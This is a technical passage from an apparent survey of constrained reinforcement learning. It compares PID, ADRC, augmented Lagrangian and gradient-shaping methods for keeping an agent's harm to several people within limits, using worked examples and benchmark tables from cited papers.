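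Two papers from 2026 arrived at essentially the same remedy. Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, formulate it in continuous time, and Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, in discrete steps. The controller stores a value u_i but gives the policy a different one:

λ_i = max(0, u_i + ρ_i·Δ_i)

u_i ← u_i + b·(λ_i − u_i).

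Here ρ_i is the proportional gain, and b, between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves towards the one in use. If Ana's stored value is 6, her harm is 3 below the limit and ρ_i is 1, the policy is immediately trained with a multiplier of 3. If ρ_i is 2, the multiplier in use is zero. The stored value then falls gradually, and neither value can go negative. Stooke and colleagues' proportional term also lowers the multiplier in use immediately.

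Centorrino and colleagues prove that this kind of controller converges exponentially when the objective is strongly convex (curved by at least some fixed amount in every direction) and the limits are linear. Ana's scheduling problem meets these conditions, but training a neural network usually doesn't. The researchers use derivative control only for requirements that must hold with equality, so their theory doesn't cover a derivative term on a harm limit.

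Sohrabi and colleagues discuss a riskier remedy called "dual restarts", which reset a multiplier to zero as soon as the estimated harm falls below its limit. They warn that a noisy estimate can trigger a reset by mistake. If Ana's true harm is 0.5 above her limit and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the controller would wrongly remove her protection in about 16% of rounds.

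Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, replaced the running total with a weighted average of recent excesses. On one Safety Gym task with a cost limit of 25, this version met the limit with a good return, while their ordinary PID controller often exceeded it. But an average of excesses falls to zero when harm stays at the limit, so it can't keep the multiplier positive there. Their pseudocode avoids this by never letting the average fall, so it can't undo an earlier overreaction.

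### Newer controllers

The active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) method of Zhang and colleagues, published in 2026, changes both the target and how the designer chooses the gains. It treats everything that moves harm unpredictably, such as noise and changes in the policy, as a single disturbance. An observer, a small running calculation, estimates this disturbance from recent costs so that the multiplier can counteract it.

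The controller also begins with a lenient target and tightens it. If Ana's harm starts at 6 and is not yet changing, the target after t rounds is

r(t) = 3 + 3·(1 + c·t)·e^(−c·t),

where c sets the speed of tightening. The target starts at 6 and approaches 3 without crossing it, which avoids a violent first response. It also builds excess harm into the plan. With c = 0.1, the permitted excess adds up to 60 units even if the agent follows the target perfectly. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not beside Ana's real home.

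Once the target has settled at the limit, the update is an ordinary PID rule with gains

K_P = k_p + ω·k_d, K_I = ω·k_p and K_D = k_d + ω,

where ω is the speed of the observer and k_p and k_d are two gains that the designer chooses. The system estimates a lower bound on ω from changes in cost during training.

Zhang and colleagues also ran PID and ADRC multipliers on the two simulated car tasks where the plain update had spent most of training over the limit. The cost limit was 25, and the average excess is in units of cost:

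| Task and algorithm | Time over limit, plain | Time over limit, PID | Time over limit, ADRC | Average excess, PID | Average excess, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| CarPush, DDPG | 66% | 52% | 47% | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| CarPush, TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% | 17.0 | 2.9 |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% | 27.1 | 12.3 |
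| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| RacecarGoal, DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% | 19.2 | 17.6 |

ADRC had the lowest figures in every row, but its gains over PID were small with DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal, and even in the best result the cost was over the limit for 29% of training. ADRC also did better in the final policies for a simulated swimmer, lowering the violation rate from 28% to 14% with PPO and from 38% to 12% with TRPO.

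The moving target and the observer term both seem to help. With PPO on RacecarGoal, the full method was over the limit for 33% of training, compared with 65% without the moving target, 54% without the observer term, and 79% for PID.

It is less clear how much of the improvement a better-tuned PID controller could match. The PID version used K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01 throughout. ADRC used k_p = 0.1 and k_d = 0.01, so with ω = 1, for example, its integral gain would be ten times the PID version's and its derivative gain about a hundred times. ADRC also needs tuning, since changing k_p from 0.01 to 1 raised the time over the limit from 20% to 70%.

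A controller can also act before harm reaches the limit without using a derivative. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a barrier, a penalty that grows as the room below a limit shrinks. Away from the limit, the barrier acts like a multiplier of 1/(τ × room), where a higher τ makes it sharper. With τ = 10, Ana's multiplier would be 0.1 when she has 1 unit of room and 1 when she has 0.1 units. Unlike a derivative term, the barrier works even when harm is steady, but it permanently keeps harm some distance below the limit, so Ana's would settle at about 2.91. The paper's bound on the resulting error includes the number of limits divided by τ, so a sharper barrier may be necessary with many people.

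No controller can correct for a measurement that is consistently wrong. If the system underestimates Ana's harm by 0.5, a controller that holds her measured harm at exactly 3 leaves her true harm at 3.5. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore keeps the PID formula but feeds it cost estimates corrected for underestimation.

### Choosing gains for several people

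*CSPO* notes that the drawback of PID control is having more settings to tune. Separate controllers for ten people have 30 gains in total, not counting the smoothing settings. Testing different gains also requires more training runs, which is another reason to do it in a simulator.

Sohrabi and colleagues recommend starting with a large proportional gain and then trying several integral gains around a step size that works for the plain update. In their experiments, raising the proportional gain consistently reduced overshoot, until the gain was so high that the model no longer reached its limit in the time available.

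They also found that one gain can work for many limits when all are on the same scale. They trained an image classifier in which each restricted layer could keep at most 30% of its connections. The plain update left the layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below their limits, which removed useful capacity. A controller with a proportional gain of 8 for every layer left them between 1.7 points below and 0.1 points above. These limits applied to parts of a network rather than to people, and they were already on the same scale because each layer's density was a percentage.

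The designer may first need to convert people's harms to a common scale, for example by dividing each person's harm by their limit, so that an excess of 0.2 always means 20% over the limit. This fails for someone like Carl, whose limit is zero, so the designer would need to divide his harm by another reference level.

Stooke and colleagues' rescaling solves only part of the problem. They multiply the cost's contribution to the policy update by the ratio of two gradient sizes, which for several people would be

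β_i = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_i‖.

A gradient here measures how the return or the harm changes as the policy's parameters change. They tested the correction on PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.001. Multiplying the rewards by 10 without the correction had the same effect as dividing every gain by 10, but once the correction was added, the size of the rewards made almost no difference. A variant that compared changes in the policy's behaviour also worked, but less evenly.

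For Ana, the correction would cancel the effect of using minutes on the policy update but not on the excess that the controller receives, so her gains would still have to be 60 times smaller, rather than 3,600 times. Measurement noise also distorts the ratio. If the true gradient of Ben's harm has size 1 and the error has size 2 in an unrelated direction, the measured size is about 2.2, so Ben's harm gets less than half its intended weight.

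Even on a common scale, using the same gains for everyone leads to unequal treatment if the system measures some people's harm less precisely. Suppose the typical measurement error is 0.1 for Ana and 1 for Ben, and the correct multiplier for each is 1. With K_P = 3 and no smoothing, these errors move Ana's multiplier by about 0.3 and Ben's by about 3. If the errors are normally distributed and the integral terms are correct, Ben's multiplier is zero in about 37% of rounds.

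Liu and colleagues adapt each constraint's gain automatically by dividing it by the typical size of that constraint's recent excess. This stops a constraint with large numbers from dominating, but measurement noise lowers the gain just as a real violation does. If Ana and Ben are both truly 0.5 over their limits, with the same errors as before and no smoothing, Ben's gain is less than half of Ana's, so his multiplier rises less than half as fast.

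Smoothing Ben's measurements separately has a similar drawback. Keeping 99% of the old average in each round would reduce the random movement in his multiplier from 3 to about 0.2. But if his harm suddenly rose, the average would take 69 rounds to reflect half of the increase. Lower gains and heavier smoothing both reduce the effect of poor measurement, but they expose Ben to longer periods of excess harm.

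The designer can handle the error in Ben's measurements in other ways. A better sensor would reduce it directly. Averaging over more episodes would also reduce it, but matching Ana's precision would take 100 times as many. Training with a stricter limit for Ben, such as 2.5 instead of 3, leaves a margin for a slow response, but the agent then does less work beside his home.

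## Augmented Lagrangians

PID control damps the swings in harm by changing the multiplier's update rule. An augmented Lagrangian damps them by adding a quadratic penalty on each person's excess harm to the objective that the agent maximises. The penalty takes effect immediately, while the multiplier is still adjusting.

### A penalty that switches off

Let g_i = J_i(π) − d_i be person i's excess, which is negative when there is room to spare. The augmented Lagrangian is

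L_σ(π, λ) = J(π) − (1/2σ) Σ [max(0, λ_i + σ·g_i)² − λ_i²],

where the penalty coefficient σ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. While λ_i + σ·g_i is positive, person i's term works out to λ_i·g_i + ½σ·g_i², which is the ordinary charge plus a quadratic one. Once harm is more than λ_i/σ below the limit, the term is constant, and the agent gains nothing by reducing that person's harm further.

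An extra unit of harm to person i therefore increases the agent's penalty by max(0, λ_i + σ·g_i), which is called the effective multiplier. Suppose Ana's limit is 3, her multiplier is 1 and σ = 2. Her effective multiplier is 3 when her harm is 4, 1 when it is 3, and 0 when it is 2.5 or less. Under the plain Lagrangian it would be 1 in all three cases.

### The method of multipliers

The classic algorithm, called the method of multipliers, keeps the multipliers fixed while the agent trains until it has maximised L_σ. It then replaces each multiplier with its effective value:

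λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + σ·g_i).

This is the usual update with σ as the dual step size. If Ana is the only person, the task loss is ½(x − 4)² and the correct multiplier is 1, then the schedule that maximises L_σ exceeds her limit by (1 − λ)/(1 + σ). With σ = 9 and a multiplier that starts at 0, the excess is 0.1 after the first round of training, 0.01 after the second and 0.001 after the third.

The plain method with a dual step size of 9 would never settle. The agent would work 4 hours, which raises the multiplier to 9, and then stop working, which brings it back to 0. The augmented method exceeds Ana's harm limit only slightly, but this applies only to the policy at the end of each round. Ana may suffer more harm while the agent is still searching for that policy.

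Training a neural network to completion in every round is too expensive. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien therefore study a version that takes one gradient step on the policy and then updates the multipliers with a separate dual step size α, no larger than σ:

λ_i ← (1 − α/σ)·λ_i + (α/σ)·max(0, λ_i + σ·g_i).

When harm is near or above the limit, this update adds the usual α·g_i to the multiplier. When harm is well below the limit, the multiplier shrinks by a fixed fraction α/σ per round. The anti-windup controllers of Centorrino and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues have the same form, with σ as the proportional gain and b = α/σ.

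### Damping and hard-to-reach solutions

The effective multiplier is λ + σ·g, so Ana's harm follows the same equation of motion as under PI control, with σ in place of the proportional gain. A large enough σ therefore stops the oscillation.

The penalty can also make training settle on solutions that the plain Lagrangian misses. Suppose long jobs are more efficient, so that x hours of work beside Ana's home earn ½x². The agent must choose a fixed number of hours, up to 4. Ana's harm is again x, and her limit is 3. The best permitted choice is 3 hours, which earns 4.5.

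No multiplier makes the plain method settle at 3 hours. Below a multiplier of 2 the agent prefers 4 hours, and above 2 it prefers none. A multiplier of 3 balances the gain against the multiplier's penalty at 3 hours, but the Lagrangian is at its lowest there, so any small change moves the agent further away. Adding the augmented Lagrangian's penalty term with σ = 2 turns that low point into a peak, and an agent that starts with any positive number of hours will move to 3.

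Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that, under standard regularity conditions, a large enough coefficient makes any strict local solution of the constrained problem stable under training. A local solution is one that no small permitted change improves, so it need not be the best policy overall.

An agent that can randomise can do better here by working 4 hours with probability 3/4 and otherwise not at all. Ana's expected harm is then 3, and the agent earns 6 on average. The penalty is therefore most useful for reaching new solutions when the policy can't represent such a mixture.

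It also helps agents that do randomise. In the earlier example with actions a and b, the plain method alternated forever between 6 units of harm to Ana and 6 to Ben. Suppose that σ = 1, and that Ana's multiplier starts at 0.3 and Ben's at 0. The agent then chooses action a with probability 0.475, so Ana's expected harm is 2.85. Both multipliers become 0.15, and from the next round each person's expected harm is exactly 3.

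*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the last policy converges even with several limits and without an entropy bonus. The main result covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and assumes that an episode can start in any state. Halving the error takes 64 times as many gradient evaluations, while in the same researchers' entropy-based method it takes about 11 times as many steps. On a small grid world, the augmented method converged smoothly while a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating.

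### When the coefficient is too large

A very large coefficient makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning the objective curves far more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose that c = 0, so work beside one home doesn't affect the other, and that Ben's limit is too loose to matter. The curvature is then 1 + σ for hours beside Ana's home but still 1 for hours beside Ben's.

The agent's learning rate has to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves more sharply. If the penalty coefficient is σ and the learning rate is 1/(1 + σ), the error in Ben's hours halves at every step when σ is 1, but takes 69 steps to halve when σ is 99. A very strong penalty on Ana's harm can therefore slow the rest of the agent's learning.

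### The equivalence with PI control

The matching equations of motion are no coincidence. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien compare the single-step augmented method with dual optimistic ascent, their name for PI control of the multipliers. It changes a multiplier by

α·g + ω·(g − g_prev),

where g_prev is the previous excess and ω is the proportional gain. They prove that if a requirement must hold with equality and ω = σ, both methods produce exactly the same sequence of policies from suitable starting multipliers.

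For example, suppose Ana's harm must equal 3 exactly, with σ = 2, α = 1 and a policy learning rate of 0.25. At 4 hours of work and a stored multiplier of 0, the effective multiplier is 2, so the agent cuts its work to 3.5 hours. The stored multiplier then rises to 0.5, and the effective multiplier becomes 0.5 + 2·0.5 = 1.5. PI control starting from a multiplier of 2 gives the same value, 2 + 0.5 + 2·(0.5 − 1) = 1.5. Both methods give the policy the same gradient at every step, so the result also holds for other first-order optimisers, such as Adam.

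For inequality constraints such as harm limits, the augmented method and PI control can behave differently during training because they apply the max with zero at different points. Suppose both methods have the same gains and start with a stored multiplier of 1 and an effective multiplier of 3, and Ana's harm goes from 4 to 2 and then to 3. The effective multiplier drops to 0 under both methods when her harm is 2. When her harm rises to 3, the augmented method gives 0.5, but PI control gives 2 because it responds to the whole rise from 2 to 3.

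Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that with ω = σ and suitable step sizes, the methods converge locally to the same solutions if every active limit has a positive multiplier. The augmented method may converge more slowly when α is much smaller than σ, because unneeded multipliers shrink by only α/σ per round.

The equivalence no longer holds if the agent takes several policy steps between multiplier updates. An augmented objective changes the effective multiplier at each step, while PI control leaves it fixed until the next update. In the example with a return of ½x², a fixed multiplier of 3 would push the agent away from 3 hours during the extra steps. The equivalence also fails for second-order optimisers, which use curvature to choose their steps, because a fixed multiplier lacks the penalty's curvature. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in both cases.

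In deliberately simple experiments, they minimised ½x² subject to e^x = e, whose solution is x = 1, and the two methods followed identical paths from x = 2. They then doubled ω whenever the violation failed to shrink by at least 1% in a step, a schedule borrowed from augmented Lagrangian methods. This reduced the multiplier's overshoot and stopped x from overshooting its solution. The tests had one variable, one equality constraint and no noise, so they confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

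### What survives noisy policy gradients

Reinforcement learning often violates the single-step condition. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for instance, usually reuses each batch of episodes for several policy steps. An augmented version can use the cost advantages to estimate how each step has changed the harm, and adjust the penalty before collecting new episodes. It may therefore work better than PI control, but only if those estimates are accurate.

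The damping should carry over, but the sensitivity to noise does too, because σ multiplies measurement errors as a proportional gain does. These errors don't always cancel out, since the effective multiplier can't go below zero. If someone's correct multiplier is 0 and their harm is exactly at the limit, a typical error of 0.5 with σ = 10 gives an average weight of about 2, so the agent gives up permitted work. Using the same episodes to estimate both the excess and the direction that reduces it adds another bias, because the errors in the two estimates are correlated. Using separate episodes would avoid this bias but require more data.

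In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty coefficient while training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had three limits, on how often its joints could exceed set values for position, speed and torque. Training succeeded with 1, 10 and 20 times the default coefficient. At 50 times the default, the robot broke the torque limit, and at 100 times the default, it broke the position limit. The researchers suggest that the large penalty amplified estimation noise.

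The evidence for this is weak because the sweep appears to have used one run per setting. In a separate test of the default coefficient with five random seeds, average torque violations near the end of training exceeded the limit in four runs. The failures at 50 and 100 times the default may therefore be due to chance.

### Augmented methods in reinforcement learning

In 2023 Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combined the augmented Lagrangian with PPO. Their method, APPO, uses σ both as the penalty coefficient and as the dual step size, and raises it when violations are large. They tested it on eight simulated robot tasks with one limit each. The costs are shown with 95% confidence intervals:

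| Task | Cost limit | Return, plain | Return, PID | Return, APPO | Cost, APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 103.12 | 997.5 | 1,038.6 | 1,062.9 | 102.2 ± 6.6 |
| Humanoid Run | 20.14 | 4,953.5 | 4,989.8 | 4,989.2 | 18.8 ± 2.7 |
| Ball Circle | 3 | 727.6 | 761.1 | 768.1 | 2.3 ± 7.5 |
| Car Circle | 3 | 1,239.5 | 1,204.8 | 1,262.9 | 2.1 ± 2.3 |
| Point Goal | 25 | 16.2 | 11.3 | 23.6 | 24.3 ± 19.7 |
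| Car Goal | 25 | 28.1 | 15.5 | 28.1 | 18.5 ± 25.0 |
| Point Button | 25 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 20.4 ± 25.1 |
| Car Button | 25 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 23.9 ± 52.3 |

All three methods had average costs within the limits, and APPO's return was the highest or close to it on every task. But the interval for Car Button extends to about three times the limit, so the averages don't show that individual runs were safe.

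Later comparisons are less favourable to APPO. *CSPO* reran the methods with a cost limit of 25. APPO scored lower than the plain method on Ant (2,961 against 3,134) and Humanoid (6,093 against 6,415), but higher on Hopper (1,230 against 607) and slightly higher on PointGoal. PID control scored higher than APPO on Hopper (1,579) but far lower on PointGoal (6.4 against 23.1). The ranking seems to depend on the task and the tuning.

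Ding and colleagues reran APPO with several limits at once and compared it with their own method, PPO-EAL. Their penalty starts only when harm exceeds the limit. Below the limit the ordinary multiplier still applies in full, so the agent keeps its incentive to reduce harm further until the multiplier falls. One version also has a derivative term in the multiplier update. These are the results for the four-legged robot, averaged over the last 100 training iterations of a single run:

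| Method | Position violations (limit 1%) | Speed violations (limit 0.1%) | Torque violations (limit 0.005%) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multipliers | 0.78% | 0.076% | 0.0043% | 27.07 |
| APPO | 0.71% | 0.13% | 0.011% | 26.93 |
| PPO-EAL | 0.72% | 0.094% | 0.0042% | 27.54 |
| PPO-EAL with derivative term | 0.84% | 0.081% | 0.0036% | 27.59 |

The plain method met all three limits here and APPO missed two, so a quadratic penalty doesn't guarantee better control. Over five seeds, PPO-EAL's average torque violations were 0.0084% without the derivative term and 0.0042% with it. The derivative term may therefore have improved safety more than the penalty did.

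Ding and colleagues also tried their method on a real robot arm that fitted gears onto shafts. It succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 30% for PPO without a limit, and in successful trials it reduced the peak contact force from 53 to 29 newtons. They didn't compare it with plain multipliers on the real arm, so the benefit may come from having any limit rather than from their method in particular. The peaks could be well above 15 newtons because the limit allowed forces above that level up to 0.2% of the time.

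Lu and colleagues found that their augmented method performed about as well in larger simulated control tasks as established methods, including PPO with plain multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to multipliers produced by a network.

### One coefficient or one per person

APPO and PPO-EAL both use a single penalty coefficient, σ, for all limits. This pushes the agent hardest to reduce whichever person's harm is measured in the units that give the largest numbers. Suppose σ = 1 and Ana and Ben are both 1 hour over their limits, but the system records Ana's harm in minutes and Ben's in hours. The quadratic penalty is ½·60² = 1,800 for Ana and ½ for Ben, so the agent will concentrate on reducing Ana's harm.

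The four-legged robot's limits also differ widely in scale, with the limit on position violations 200 times the limit on torque violations. If both were at twice their limits, the position multiplier would rise 200 times as fast, because the position excess would be 200 times larger and PPO-EAL also uses one dual step size for both. This may help explain why the robot exceeded the torque limit so often, though that limit may also have been harder to meet.

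Putting everyone's harm on a common scale removes this mismatch. As with shared PID gains, though, it doesn't help people whose harm is measured less precisely.

APPO's rule for raising the coefficient σ also links people. It combines all the excesses into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares, and raises σ when this number exceeds 1/σ. With σ = 1, if Ana is 2 units over her limit and Ben is exactly at his, the combined number is 2 and σ rises for both. Ben's weight then becomes more sensitive to measurement errors because of a violation that didn't affect him. A designer could avoid this by giving each person a separate coefficient σ_i and raising it only when that person's excess fails to shrink.

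*CSPO* sets separate coefficients automatically, using

σ_i = a_i / ‖∇g_i‖²,

where a_i is between 0 and 1 and ∇g_i measures how strongly the policy's parameters affect person i's harm. The coefficient adjusts to the units of each person's harm, so changing Ana's from hours to minutes leaves her penalty the same. The multiplier update still needs its own correction for units.

The formula also gives a very large coefficient to anyone whose harm barely responds to small changes in the policy, and noise in the gradient makes the coefficient unreliable. *CSPO* therefore smooths the coefficient and keeps it within fixed bounds. With one limit per task, the method scored higher than APPO on Car Goal (27.1 against 26.0) and Point Button (10.2 against 9.0) while staying within the limit. *CSPO* gives the formula for several limits but does not test it.

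## How one person's multiplier affects another's

All the multipliers act on the same policy, so people's limits aren't independent even when each person has a separate multiplier, dual step size and penalty coefficient. When Ana's multiplier rises and the agent works fewer hours beside her home, Ben hears less noise too, so his multiplier also changes.

### Prices that depend on other people's limits

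In the running example with c = 0.5, if Ben agrees to raise his limit from 3 to 4, his multiplier falls from 4/3 to zero and Ana's rises from 4/3 to 2.4. Ana's multiplier rises even though her limit and her sensitivity to noise haven't changed.

Both limits had been restraining the agent. Until Ben's limit reaches 3.6, each increase of 0.1 lowers his multiplier by 0.22 and raises Ana's by 0.18.

When Ben's limit is 4, his harm stays at 3.6 because Ana's limit protects him too. If Ana moved away and the designer deleted her limit, the best schedule would raise Ben's harm to 4, and his multiplier would have to climb from 0 to 1.6. With α = 0.1 under the plain update, he would suffer at least 16 units of excess harm during that climb. A designer should therefore retrain in a simulator before removing anyone's limit, even if everyone else's harm seems to be below their limits.

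With c = 1, an hour of work harms Ana and Ben equally wherever the agent does it. The best schedule is 1.5 hours beside each home, and the two multipliers must add up to 2.5, but any split between them is correct. Raising Ana's limit alone doesn't improve the objective, because Ben's identical limit still applies. Lowering hers alone by 0.1 lowers the objective by about 0.25, and raising both limits by 0.1 raises it by about 0.25. Neither multiplier can therefore be read as the effect of changing one person's limit alone.

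The final split between Ana's and Ben's multipliers depends on their starting values. Both multipliers move by the same amount, so they end at 1.25 each if they start at zero, but at 1.75 and 0.75 if Ana's starts at 1 and Ben's at 0. If the measurements of their harm have separate errors, the split also drifts at random. Ana's multiplier could double while everyone's expected harm stayed the same.

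### Swings in the total, delays in the difference

The shared policy also changes how the multipliers move during training. The following calculation is a simple illustration, not a published result. It assumes that training is continuous, measurements are exact, the policy learns at a rate of 1, and both multipliers stay above zero. As before, the task loss is quadratic and harm is proportional to hours of work. For Ana,

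x1′ = 4 − x1 − λ_1 − c·λ_2

λ_1′ = α(x1 + c·x2 − 3),

and Ben's equations have the same form. Let s be the distance of the total hours, x1 + x2, from their final value, and let q be the difference, x1 − x2. Adding and subtracting the equations for Ana and Ben gives

s″ + s′ + α(1 + c)²·s = 0

q″ + q′ + α(1 − c)²·q = 0.

The factor 1 + c is squared because the interaction affects both the hours and the harm. Raising both multipliers by 1 lowers the hours at each place by 1 + c, and cutting an hour at both places lowers each person's harm by 1 + c.

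With a step size of α = 0.25, a single person's harm falls to the limit without oscillating. With two people and c = 0.5, their total harm oscillates at this step size, as it would at any α above 0.11. The difference between their harms doesn't oscillate, but takes about 15 units of time to shrink by 63%.

For n people who all affect one another equally, 1 + c becomes 1 + (n − 1)c. The table uses c = 0.5 and sets each person's limit at half the harm an unrestrained agent would cause them, as in the example with Ana and Ben. Training starts with 4 hours at each place and every multiplier at zero.

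| People | α above which harm oscillates | Second peak in harm at α = 0.25 | Proportional gain that stops the oscillation at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | none | none needed |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.4% over the limit | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 11% over | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 28% over | 0.15 |

The oscillation is negligible for two people but not for ten. A step size tuned on one person could therefore cause large swings after the designer adds more people.

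With ten people, lowering the step size α to 0.008 stops the oscillation, but differences between people then take about 480 units of time to shrink by 63%, instead of 15. Adding a proportional gain of 0.15 at α = 0.25 also stops the oscillation, but lengthens that time only to about 16. PID control or an augmented Lagrangian is therefore more useful with many people than with one, at least while measurement noise is low.

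Differences between multipliers that shrink slowly matter because they determine who suffers the excess harm. Suppose Ana's multiplier is 0.67 and Ben's is 2, when both should be 1.33. Their sum is correct, so total harm is close to its correct value of 6, and a graph of it would not reveal the problem. But the harm to Ana settles at about 3.2 and the harm to Ben at about 2.8, and more than a third of that gap remains 15 units of time later.

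Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, extends this result to any number of active limits. If the objective is equally curved in all the relevant directions, the limits separate into independent patterns, like the total and the difference here. The pattern in which the harms respond most strongly oscillates first. Adding limits doesn't make oscillation more likely if their effects on the policy are equally strong but unrelated, but if K limits have nearly identical effects, the step size at which oscillation starts falls in proportion to 1/K. In real networks, the objective is not equally curved in every direction, and Baelde leaves that case open.

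Software defaults already seem to be in the range that causes oscillation. For a single limit, oscillation starts when the multiplier's step size exceeds 0.25 times the policy's, if the curvature and the harm's sensitivity to the policy are both 1. Baelde found that the multiplier's default step size was 117 to 167 times the policy's in three widely used implementations. These figures are upper bounds on the effective ratio, because the policy takes many steps for each multiplier update.

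A second problem arises if harm changes in a regular cycle, for example because noise disturbs people more at night. Measured harm follows the cycle, but a critic trained on old data may average over it. The multiplier and the policy then respond to different estimates of how work affects harm. Baelde shows that if the mismatch is large enough and the cycle is about twice as fast as the system's natural oscillation, the swings grow instead of dying out.

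In a simple numerical model with one limit and a step-size ratio of 100, growth began when the two sensitivities differed by more than 18% of their average. For ten nearly identical limits, the formula for several limits gives a threshold of about 6%. Using the critic's estimate in both updates removes this resonance, but any constant bias in the critic then becomes a lasting error in the harm itself.

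Multipliers can also affect one another directly if a single network produces them all. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* describes this effect in a network that assigns a multiplier to every state. If the multiplier for one state overshoots or updates late, the error spreads to similar states and makes the policy fluctuate more. A network that assigned multipliers to people would probably have the same problem with people it treats as similar.

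### Redundant and conflicting limits

How two limits interact depends on whether the same policy change helps both people. A common measure is the cosine similarity of the two harms' gradients, which compares the directions in which changing the policy's parameters would change each harm fastest. It is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For Ana and Ben it is 2c/(1 + c²), or 0.8 when c = 0.5.

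*Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines two limits as redundant if the similarity is at least a threshold κ, and conflicting if it is at most −σ. Its example is a car that must stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. In the situation illustrated, staying in the lane and avoiding collisions are redundant, while staying in the lane conflicts with the minimum speed. These relationships depend on the current policy, so they can change during training.

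Suppose the limits conflict, with c = −0.5, so that an hour of work beside one home spares the other person some harm, perhaps by drawing traffic away. The difference between the hours worked beside the two homes then oscillates most easily, and the total adjusts slowly. Ana and Ben take turns exceeding their limits, instead of exceeding them together as they do when the limits are redundant.

Yao and colleagues point out that neither relationship is a problem in principle, since averaging the gradients should still lead to the best policy. But they argue that during learning, redundant limits make the agent too cautious and conflicting limits trap it near its starting policy.

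Their method, Gradient Shaping, chooses a single limit for each policy update:

1. Put the limits in random order and keep the first.
2. Go through the rest, keeping a limit only if it is neither redundant nor conflicting with any limit already kept.
3. Pick one of the kept limits at random and use its gradient, multiplied by its multiplier and by the fraction of limits kept.

They compared this with three alternatives: using every limit's gradient, using one at random, and using only the limit that the agent exceeds most. Simulated robots had to follow a circular path without crossing a boundary or going too fast. A harder version added a minimum speed. The table shows results averaged over four learning algorithms, with the highest cost given as a multiple of its limit:

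| Gradients used | Drone, two limits: reward | Drone: highest cost | Car, three limits: reward | Car: highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all limits | 230 | 0.84 | 22 | 2.94 |
| one at random | 425 | 2.21 | 213 | 1.44 |
| most exceeded only | 242 | 0.84 | 5 | 2.73 |
| Gradient Shaping | 367 | 0.92 | 197 | 0.72 |

Gradient Shaping was the only method that combined a high reward with an average cost below the limit in both tasks. It also did better than using every gradient in a task where a simulated robot had to reach goals. With two limits, its reward was 16.7 rather than 1.5, and its highest cost was 0.84 rather than 1.03.

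It was less reliable for a ball-shaped robot with two limits, which exceeded at least one limit by 3% to 20% with all four learning algorithms. The robot's average highest cost was also slightly worse than with every gradient included (1.10 against 1.03).

To test larger numbers of limits, Yao and colleagues added near-copies of the existing ones, with slightly different speeds and boundary positions. Gradient Shaping performed consistently as the number grew. Using every gradient, or only the gradient of the most exceeded limit, did not produce safe policies. Picking a gradient at random earned high rewards but broke limits, because the more numerous type of limit was chosen more often. The test favours Gradient Shaping, which removes near-copies, so the result is weaker evidence of how the method would perform for many people with different needs.

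The Ana and Ben calculation suggests another explanation for the excessive caution. When two redundant limits are exceeded, both multipliers rise in response to nearly the same excess, so the combined penalty grows up to twice as fast as it would for one limit, and overshoots. If that is the main cause, damping the multipliers would help without leaving anyone out.

### Leaving out a person's gradient

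Each update under Gradient Shaping uses only one limit. This harms nobody when the skipped limit is a near-copy of a robot's speed limit, but when each limit belongs to a person, the update ignores everyone else. The person is chosen at random, so nobody is permanently excluded, but the random choice also weakens the average penalty.

If κ is below 0.8, Ana's and Ben's limits are redundant, and the method keeps only one of them. It halves that person's gradient because half of the limits remain. Each person is chosen half the time, so the policy receives, on average, a quarter of the penalty that the multipliers set. To compensate, the multipliers must reach 5.33 instead of 1.33. With the plain update and α = 0.1, each person's excess harm during training must then add up to at least 53 units instead of 13.

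When ten people's limits are mutually redundant, the average penalty is 1/100 of the full one, so the minimum excess is 100 times as high at the same step size. If the ten limits were independent, the penalty would be 1/10 of the full one. A designer could raise α to compensate, but no single value would be right, because the factor changes whenever limits become redundant or cease to be redundant.

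The method also ignores how close each person is to their limit. Suppose Ben's limit is 4, so that Ana's multiplier is 2.4 and his is zero. If the random order puts Ben first, the method drops Ana's gradient as redundant, keeps Ben's, and multiplies it by zero. The update then includes no penalty, although Ana's limit is the only one restraining the agent.

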